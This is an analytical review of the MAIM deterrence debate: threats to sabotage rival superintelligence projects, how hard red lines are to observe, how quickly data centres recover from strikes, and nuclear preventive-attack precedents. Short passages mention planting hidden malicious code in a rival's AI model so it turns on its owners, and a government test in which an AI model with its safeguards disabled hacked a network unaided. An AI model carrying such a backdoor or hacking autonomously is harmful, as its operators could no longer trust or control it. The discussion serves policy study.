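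Inspections might help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because governments need inspections to monitor the line the threat depends on, and they need a working threat to get inspections. To avoid this problem, a government would have to threaten something unconnected with dangerous AI, which the other side would probably treat as blackmail. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, also argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the plan assumes.

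Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the limit. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russia can't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew the jet was safe. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that "AGI" would be too vague to serve as a threshold. They propose starting with a rough line, refining it through talks and, if the talks fail, using mild sabotage to show where it is.

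A vague threat can deter, but AI is a harder case than examples from military conflict or law. Both sides can recognise a national blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace, even if they disagree about how serious it is. A recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, would happen in a company's private software, and the company itself might not know when it had begun. The legal standard of "reasonable" is also vague, but courts have had centuries to work out what it means, and a person who misjudges it does not usually face a military attack.

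Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or gathers enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Factories and data centres are easier to watch than research methods, and an attacker would have more time to act. But an earlier line would delay many of AI's benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope to allow ordinary AI development and forbid only the dangerous kind. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could also support earlier lines if a line at recursion proved too late. They and Abecassis still disagree about how much useful AI to give up for a wider margin of safety.

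### Is losing the project enough to deter?

A government can deter a rival by denial, which means making the rival's action likely to fail, or by punishment, which means making the rival suffer even if the action succeeds. MAIM relies mostly on denial. Abecassis doubts that denial would be enough, because the prize is so large and sabotage may only delay a rival from reaching it.

Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 5. If rivals have an 80% chance of stopping the project for good, the government still expects a net gain of 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, so it goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter it. Now suppose sabotage always succeeds but only delays the project, and late superintelligence is still worth 60. The government expects a net gain of 60 − 5 = 55, so it still goes ahead. To deter it, rivals would have to add a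 punishment, such as attacks on its economy or armed forces. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider punishment less stable and more likely to escalate than denial.

The arithmetic is based on the assumption that leaders care only about average outcomes. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might abandon a project that was likely to fail, even if the possible gain justified the risk. He also thinks fear could make them reckless, particularly if they expected the other side to build superintelligence first, since giving up the project then wouldn't make them safe. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a country that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

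Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every bid. If rivals made their strongest threats against the riskiest methods, a determined country might choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. And if it hardened its data centres and refused all talks, its rivals would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions" and could consider their next steps.

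The first two points are reasonable, but they concern slowing a race, whereas the original argument was that nobody would enter one. The third is less convincing. MAIM gives governments a reason to fear sabotage, and a government that feared sabotage would harden its data centres even if it had no plan to attack anyone. Rivals who treated hardening as proof of aggression could attack a country that was only protecting itself from them.

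### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the target could deter the saboteur. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear policy that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore have to weigh a risk of nuclear war now against American domination that might never come. A missile strike would be riskier than hacking because, as Delaney notes, the United States seemingly couldn't know that a strike with China's long-range missiles was non-nuclear.

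Hendrycks and Khoja's point that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation doesn't answer this objection, because here the target is the one retaliating. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article does address it, calling a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and accepting that this would be a plausible, though destabilising, way for a country to escape MAIM.

Another obstacle is that governments are used to treating AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They have a point, but atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before anyone had to take that idea seriously. There may be no such demonstration of superintelligence's power until it is too late to use force.

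The most recent assessment, by Rendall and colleagues in October 2026, falls between the two camps. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If they are right, governments would be most willing to attack in the last months of the race, when Abecassis thinks there might be too little time to act.

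### Prediction and recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that governments will threaten or sabotage one another's bids for superintelligence whether or not anyone recommends it. They also recommend that governments organise these threats and sabotage into a stable system.

In a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it causes such a delay, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

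By Delaney's own definitions, the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months is 42%, because that delay needs only the first two steps. He gives the chance as 25%, but that is the chance that the United States also backs down. Neither figure includes the best outcome for a supporter of MAIM, in which the threat is enough and nobody has to attack. Delaney does mention that an American government that expected sabotage might choose not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

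Readers of Delaney's review disagreed with his numbers in both directions. One put the three chances at 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% overall, but expected mostly hacking and gave direct strikes only about a 20% chance. He thought low-level sabotage would delay superintelligence for a few years without producing an agreement, then fail because better security kept the hackers out or because training became cheap enough to hide. If efficiency tripled each year, a billion-dollar training run would cost about $4 million after five years. Another reader doubted that elderly party leaders would become sure enough of their own downfall to risk a war, particularly when Chinese technology executives could always tell them that China was only slightly behind.

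Doubts about whether leaders will believe in superintelligence, or dare to attack, mainly weaken the prediction. Unclear red lines weaken the recommendation more than the prediction, because a frightened government can attack without announcing a threshold, but a stable system needs both sides to know roughly what is forbidden. The limits of sabotage weaken both claims. If sabotage can't stop a project, the threat of it won't keep countries out of the race, however well it is organised.

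The distinction also matters for Hendrycks and Khoja's main defence, that critics blame MAIM for dangers of the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a mistaken attack even if nobody had heard of MAIM, and they say that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make such attacks less likely. This is a strong argument if governments are going to sabotage each other anyway. But if China would otherwise have left American data centres alone, persuading it that American superintelligence would threaten its survival, and that sabotage was a legitimate response, would create a new danger. Delaney says that a supporter of MAIM should want, among other things, to raise China's concern about a race.

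Whether MAIM is desirable is largely a separate question from whether it will happen. Delaney's framework compares a slower, shared development of superintelligence with a faster American one, and allows for the chance of nuclear war. Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%, and an American official considers a future shared with China 70% as good as one led by America. The official would then value a successful MAIM at 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) and an American race at 0.5. If the official values nuclear war at zero, MAIM stops being the better choice once its chance of causing one reaches about 11%. Somebody who thought alignment almost hopeless without a pause would accept a much higher risk of war.

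American security experts have continued to recommend protecting AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published that July, calls for a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI, with commitments to respond through measures such as economic sanctions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure would let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Both proposals would use deterrence to prevent the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Security Priorities* favors ambiguity, recommending a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a deliberately less specific public statement for adversaries.

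## Could sabotage or strikes stop an AI project?

To stop a rival's AI project, an attacker would have to know when it had become dangerous, be able to reach it, and delay it for long enough to matter. Hendrycks and colleagues based their plan for deterrence on the belief that rivals could do all this fairly easily. Since they published the plan in March 2025, Iran has attacked data centres in a war and AI has become much better at breaking into networks, so that belief can now be judged against some evidence.

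### Knowing when to act

Jason Ross Arnold's main objection, in AI Frontiers, is that a foreign government can count a rival's chips and data centres and estimate their computing power, but these don't reliably show how close the rival is to superintelligence. A better algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data could matter as much, and satellites can't photograph these. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it with much less money and hardware than American frontier models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many American developers. A state programme that was trying to hide would presumably be harder to track than a company that openly wanted to build AGI.

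A government could mistake a harmless AI project for a dangerous one, or miss a dangerous one. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. The same analysts might miss a powerful new model design. False alarms are a particular problem because harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. Foreign spies have a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous project and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless one. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. Even if they wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless projects, about one alarm in six would be false.

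Power use and cooling help distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. According to the Modern War Institute, a rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of conventional processors, and needs far more cooling. The locations of AI data centres are also hard to keep secret. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a giant AI campus under construction near Abu Dhabi. The Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) confirmed that the map was accurate and that the location had not been public.

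A data center looks much the same whether its chips are training a dangerous model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that research and everyday use seem to make up a growing share of compute spending, though reliable figures are hard to get. An intelligence recursion would fall under research, so a government that watched only for huge training runs might miss it.

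Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Spying can itself raise tensions, because a spy with enough access to monitor a project could also steal from it. A country that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false reports that its AI was weak.

Delaney is more hopeful, at least about China's ability to monitor American projects. He expects an intelligence explosion to take months or years, long enough for Chinese intelligence to notice it, and he doubts that American developers have good enough security to hide their technical progress. Arnold agrees that monitoring is easier for China than for the United States, though he notes that Chinese companies help foreign observers by publishing many of their models. But Delaney thinks China might see everything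 and still not be alarmed until too late, because many influential people there are sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Spies can report what a laboratory is doing now, but they can't obtain a reliable forecast of how its next model will affect the balance of power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any AI race has this problem. That may show that MAIM doesn't cause it, but it doesn't help an attacker pick the right target.

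### Reaching the target

The largest AI sites are too big to hide. The Modern War Institute lists plans for an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one on 13,000 acres in Montana. Brookings describes data centres as hard to conceal and often physically vulnerable, because they depend on exposed power and cooling equipment.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Some companies have begun building in bunkers anyway. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes Larry Hall, who sells converted bunkers in Kansas. Hall estimates that a new underground data centre in the United States would cost over $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground, and would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary one.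 An underground shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers.

An underground shelter would add little to the cost of a large data center. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project, so a shelter costing ten times Hall's figure would add less than 7%. The delay would probably deter developers more than the price. If everyone's compute doubled every ten months, a developer who lost a year to digging would face rivals with about 2.3 times as much compute. Cooling, maintenance and expansion are also harder underground.

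Milder protection, such as perimeter walls and shielding for servers, costs only 5 to 7% extra, according to an estimate in The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, though the estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels. Brookings warns that even reinforced buildings and air defences might not reliably withstand a sustained attack by cheap drones, or one on the power supply outside the walls.

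The United Arab Emirates had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles, with Stargate UAE as its first part. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials are considering air defences and putting some facilities underground, perhaps inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. This is the kind of hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to avoid, although the Emirates is protecting itself from a neighbour at war, not from a rival worried about superintelligence.

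Data is much easier to protect than buildings. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist quoted by Jones, says the cheapest protection is to keep copies in different regions. An AI developer can do the same with its model weights, code and experiment records. But extra copies give thieves more targets, so a developer more worried about theft than physical attack might keep few.

Saved copies of a model also limit the harm from tampering. David Abecassis of MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a version saved before the sabotage, even if they don't notice the damage right away. They would lose the work done since that version and the time it took to find the fault.

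An attacker might instead cut off the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do this for months or years, because so few companies and factories can make the best AI hardware. If China did this to slow the United States, it would also hurt many of its own developers, who rely on Nvidia chips from the same Taiwanese factories, bought legally or smuggled in.

### Hacking

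Cyberattacks are less provocative than missiles, and AI is making them easier. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts.

The evaluators had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what the public version would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A leading AI company would have people watching its network, probably with help from AI of similar ability. Even after breaking in, an attacker who wanted to delay a project for months would have to do damage that the staff could not repair from backups.

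The same tools can help defenders find their weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. Hackers also tend to lose their best methods by using them, because a victim who discovers how they got in can close the gap. After a few serious attacks, a developer might disconnect its most important computers from outside networks and screen its staff more carefully. These precautions would slow the developer's own work, so even a failed campaign might gain the attacker some time.

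Abecassis has weak evidence about how such a campaign would go. In two tabletop exercises in which players acted out an AI race, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed, but he had never seen hacking, or even military strikes, stop one. He admits that the sample is limited, and the results of a game depend heavily on what its designers and players believe sabotage can do.

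### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The war with Iran provides the best real-world evidence on how data centres cope with physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that two in the Emirates took direct hits and a drone landed close to the third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power, and in some cases water from fire-fighting did further harm.

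Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. The whole Bahrain region went offline in April when a second zone there went down. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site as well, and that Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed.

On 15 September Amazon acknowledged that it could not recover any data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It gave no date for restoring service and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had nevertheless resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Amazon's statement in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

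A handful of drones and missiles put some of Amazon's sites out of use for more than six months but did little to slow the company. Amazon had committed to $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and a few weeks before the September announcement it unveiled plans for another $6 billion campus in Louisiana. An AI developer with half its chips in one place would have suffered far more. It might also have had fewer places to move its work, because a government treating AI as a military secret would probably not let that work go abroad.

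Iran's attacks may have done more harm by frightening investors than by breaking machines. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of the Abu Dhabi campus well over a year after announcing that it would. But OpenAI had already gone about nine months without signing when the war began, so the attacks can't fully explain the delay. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to make people hesitate about building AI in the Emirates. Reuters' sources expected the first phase of the campus to go ahead with better protection.

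### How long the delay would last

Suppose a project's compute doubles every ten months and an attack destroys 40% of it. If growth resumes at the same rate from the 60% that survives, the project needs about seven months (log₂(1/0.6) × 10) to recover what it lost. Faster growth shortens the delay. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the same attack would delay the project by about five months.

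Even that estimate may be too long, because an attack on a data centre doesn't cancel the chips its owner has already ordered. Without the attack, the project would have had 2^(t/10) times its original compute after *t* months. If deliveries continue on schedule, it has 2^(t/10) − 0.4 times its original compute, so it returns to its original level when 2^(t/10) = 1.4, after about five months.

The delay is even shorter if the dangerous model is further in the future. Suppose the model needs eight times as much compute as the project has today, which the project would normally reach in 30 months. After the attack, the project reaches that level when 2^(t/10) = 8.4, where t is in months. This is less than a month late, because the lost chips would have been only a small part of the total by then.

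| Share of compute destroyed | Growth resumes from what is left | Deliveries continue on schedule | Deliveries continue, and the dangerous model needs eight times today's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 months | 2.6 months | 0.4 months |
| 40% | 7.4 months | 4.9 months | 0.7 months |
| 60% | 13 months | 6.8 months | 1.0 month |
| 90% | 33 months | 9.3 months | 1.5 months |

All of these figures assume that chips keep arriving. Stopping deliveries for two years would lengthen the delay by up to two years. The figures would also rise if the attacker came back every few months to destroy the replacements, but that would be a long war.

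The figures also leave out software. If the weights survive, the developer doesn't have to repeat the training, and it can keep using its existing AI for research on whatever chips it has left. If the algorithms survive, it can also keep improving them. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. The developer could then make up for a 40% loss of compute in about nine months without buying any chips. If its compute also resumed doubling every ten months from the lower base, it would need about four months. The true delay would be somewhat longer, since researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

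A government could also give the leading project other people's chips. Suppose the project has a quarter of the country's AI compute when an attack destroys 40% of that compute, including 40% of the project's share. If the government then gives the project 90% of what survives, it will have 54% of the original total, more than twice what it started with. The attacker would have to destroy about 72% of the country's AI compute to keep the project from ending up with more than it had before. Taking so many chips from ordinary businesses would be expensive and unpopular, but a country that had just been bombed might accept it.

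A detailed model of such strikes combines these effects, using Epoch AI's data on chip clusters and the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to compare the date of superintelligence with and without an attack. It suggests that extensive strikes on compute would delay a country by very roughly one to five years. No scenario gives a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. Destroying between half and nine tenths of existing compute causes little delay if the defender keeps building. The maximum delay from destroying the main chip factories is nearly ten times as long, but the attack must come early, because by the time AI is obviously dangerous, the developer will have installed most of the chips it needs.

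So an attack would cause the longest delay when the attacker had the least evidence that it was necessary. If the attacker waited for better evidence, it would have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, and the leading project might recover quickly by taking over the surviving chips. In the model, strikes on compute alone can't stop a country determined to keep racing from eventually succeeding.

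The model assumes that the defender finds the money to rebuild on the original schedule. Private investors might refuse to fund rebuilding after a bombing, though a frightened government could fund it instead. The model also assumes that AI speeds up its own development. If that effect is weak, software would offset less of the loss and the delay would be longer. The one-to-five-year range is therefore rough, but the pattern of quick recovery when new chips keep arriving is more reliable, because the simple arithmetic also shows it.

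### Could China gain six months?

Delaney estimates a 60% chance that a frightened China would delay American AI by at least six months. By a simple calculation that assumes compute doubles every ten months, a single strike would have to destroy about a third of American AI compute to cause a six-month delay if growth resumed from what was left, or about half if deliveries continued on schedule.

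China would find it very hard to set back American AI with conventional weapons. It would have to hit more sites than the United States would in a strike on China, its armed forces are less able to fight far from home, and the United States might retaliate against China's smaller stock of chips. The detailed model's author considers such a strike almost infeasible. Delaney mentions that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years by wrecking electronics over a wide area, but China would then be starting a nuclear war to prevent a danger that might never come.

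Delaney's estimate seems to rest mostly on milder methods. He thinks China is much more likely to use cyberattacks and untraceable sabotage than missiles, and that these methods could be fairly effective because compute is still very centralised. Even if the United States managed to protect its compute, doing so would take time and money that it could otherwise spend on staying ahead. Repeated small attacks might add up to six months of delay. But he accepts that the United States might keep training in hardened underground sites or spread the work over many places.

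He also suggests that China could gain time without destroying anything. It might hide malicious code in an American model, so that the model would act against its owners at a critical moment, or just claim to have done so. The Americans might then be afraid to use the model in weapons or military planning, and superintelligence would give them no decisive advantage until they trusted it. A bare claim might not work for long, because any rival could make one and the developer could retrain the model from clean data. The claim would be more convincing if Chinese hackers had already shown that they could get into the company's computers. The United States might also react by locking down its laboratories, which would make it harder for China to see what they were doing.

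## What have preventive attacks on nuclear programmes achieved?

Nobody has yet attacked an AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence, so people who argue about such attacks take their evidence from nuclear history. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, cite Iran. The attacks that governments considered and rejected matter at least as much as those they carried out, because the rejected ones would have targeted great powers.

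### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1950

Until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some Americans wanted to use them before the monopoly ended. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds the idea widespread among military planners, who often expressed it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Air force general Orvil Anderson wrote that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy America eventually, and by that definition almost any preventive attack is self-defence. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the country to be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that the president should consider it.

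Preventive war never became official policy. In 1950 the air force removed Anderson from his post for recommending it in public. President Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns, however, that the memoirs make the thinking of those years look more settled than it was.

There were also doubts that an attack would work. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. By 1950 the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and Time's *Background For War* guessed that it had between 10 and 60. An attacker was unlikely to find them all, and meanwhile the Red Army would overrun Western Europe.

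The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was one of the few scientists who wanted to attack anyway. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in Life magazine, quotes him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair gives no source for the remark and dates it to 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. But he also reports that von Neumann had urged the United States to use atomic weapons before the Soviets could develop them. Von Neumann thought world government was inevitable, and that nobody could establish it while Soviet communism dominated half the globe.

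The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted world government, but he proposed to threaten war rather than simply start one. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three policies that people often treat as the same. The first is to attack. The second is to threaten an attack unless the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy, believing that they will probably give way. The third is to make the same threat believing that they probably won't. Perkins finds that Russell never advocated the first, and that he publicly advocated the second from 1945 to 1947. In a 1947 speech, Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would yield.

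Russell grew less hopeful in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the continued Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) wrote that if war came, the Red Army might overrun Western Europe, and that most of its educated people would die in labour camps. The first atomic bombs, he wrote, would have to fall on Western Europe. He continued: "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." He did not expect the Russians to yield without a war, though he hoped he was wrong. Perkins counts this letter as Russell's only expression, public or private, of the third policy.

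In November he told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet aggression continued, the choices were war before the Russians had atomic bombs, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, which he denied. Scholars still disagree about how to describe his position. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls it a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed pressuring the Soviets, and notes that Russell later called it the worst thing he ever said. On television in 1959, though, he said he didn't repent of it, and added that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". The same applies to anyone who threatens data centres to get a treaty.

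The United States and the Soviet Union then spent forty years as nuclear rivals without fighting a nuclear war, an outcome that Russell left off his list at Westminster. This is some evidence against the advocates of attack, but less than it seems, because even if the chance of nuclear war over those decades had been one in three, there would still have been a two-in-three chance of avoiding it.

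### China, 1963 and 1964

The American government came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), declassified documents show that its discussions of an attack were serious, although McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed them as mere talk. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. One of his officials, William Foster, recalled him musing about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. Foster also raised the idea of an "accidental drop", presumably of a bomb (*The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities*, Unredacted, 2014).

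In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China, ranging from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, who was known for his hawkish views, called open military force unrealistic if America acted alone, because China might retaliate and the world would condemn the attack. He thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with America.

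The United States never got Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would be more restrained. American officials turned to the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan, which offered commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

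The most thorough assessment came from a State Department planner, Robert Johnson. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American forces could reach China but not the other way round, so China would have good reason to be careful. In April 1964 he examined four ways to attack the programme:

1. American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
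2. The Nationalists couldn't mount an air raid alone, and the United States couldn't convincingly hide its help.
3. Agents on the ground in China might have sabotaged the sites, but there were none available.
4. A team of about 100 Nationalist saboteurs, dropped by parachute, could do great damage but not destroy a facility.

Even a successful attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson also doubted that the Americans had found all the important sites.

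He was right about the last point. China's first bomb, tested on 16 October 1964, used highly enriched uranium. Even with spy planes and satellites, American analysts had expected it to use plutonium and had suspected that Baotou housed a plutonium reactor. The Baotou site was a fuel plant that made a compound used in enriching uranium. The enrichment took place at Lanzhou, and the plutonium reactor was at Jiuquan. A raid on Baotou alone might therefore have hurt the programme, but not in the way its planners intended.

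By then President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation. His officials kept discussing force after the test, but the most senior ones no longer considered it viable unless China attacked a neighbour first. They tried to delay the programme through trade controls instead. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test, which Kennedy had reportedly expected to be the worst event of the 1960s.

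### Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied the reactor, and Israel feared it would produce plutonium for bombs. Many people still consider this the model of a successful preventive attack. According to one account, quoted by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, it ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good.

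Research using Iraqi sources has made that view hard to defend. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the attack set off a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, adds that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, so bombing it removed a smaller danger than Israel believed.

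Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, holds the opposing view. He wrote that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme after being attacked. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best, because it omits what Iraq did in the 1980s. But Yadlin could make a better case from Braut-Hegghammer's own findings. The raid made Iraq's work harder, and Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

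Both readings can be right, depending on how long after the attack one judges it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the attack there was a 30% chance that Iraq would seek a bomb, which would have taken eight years to build, and that the attack made Iraq certain to try but lengthened the work to twelve years. After ten years, the attack would have reduced the chance of an Iraqi bomb from 30% to zero, but after fifteen it would have raised the chance from 30% to 100%. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the 1991 war, which Israel had not planned and which stopped Iraq before the time gained by the attack ran out.

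A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center says that attacking a project like Osirak, a research reactor that may have been meant to give Iraq the option of a bomb later, can have very different consequences from attacking a country that is mastering every stage of making nuclear fuel. In the first case, the government may not yet have decided to build a weapon, and an attack may lead it to do so. This distinction also bears on AI.

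### Syria and Stuxnet

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. The attack had the same aim as the one on Osirak, and it is the best example of a lasting success. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Nobody has found evidence that it restarted the programme. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which may have made it easier for Syria's leaders not to retaliate. There is no sensible estimate of the delay in years, because the civil war that began in 2011 left Syria unable to build reactors. The programme was also unusually easy to stop, because it depended on a single unfinished building and a foreign supplier.

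Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. It altered their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which hoped to slow Iran's enrichment without bombing. In 2009 and 2010 Iran had to replace about 1,000 machines. Some officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted it was nearly that long, since Iran replaced the machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

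The worm also spread far beyond Natanz, which let security researchers find and analyse it. Iran then invested heavily in its own hacking. Stuxnet is probably the closest precedent for the covert sabotage that Delaney expects from China, and it caused a modest delay without a war, which is roughly what he expects. But an AI developer whose training run goes wrong can go back to a saved copy, which Iran could not do with a destroyed centrifuge.

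### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists, saying it was preventing Iran from getting a bomb. On 22 June the United States joined the attack. It used its largest conventional bombs against the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and also struck Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment, which soon leaked, put the delay to Iran's programme at only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

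The estimates differed partly because nobody outside Iran knew what had survived. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer say where the uranium was. So the attack damaged the plants but made it harder to tell how close Iran was to a weapon. Six months before the attack, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) had cited Osirak as a warning about miscalculation.

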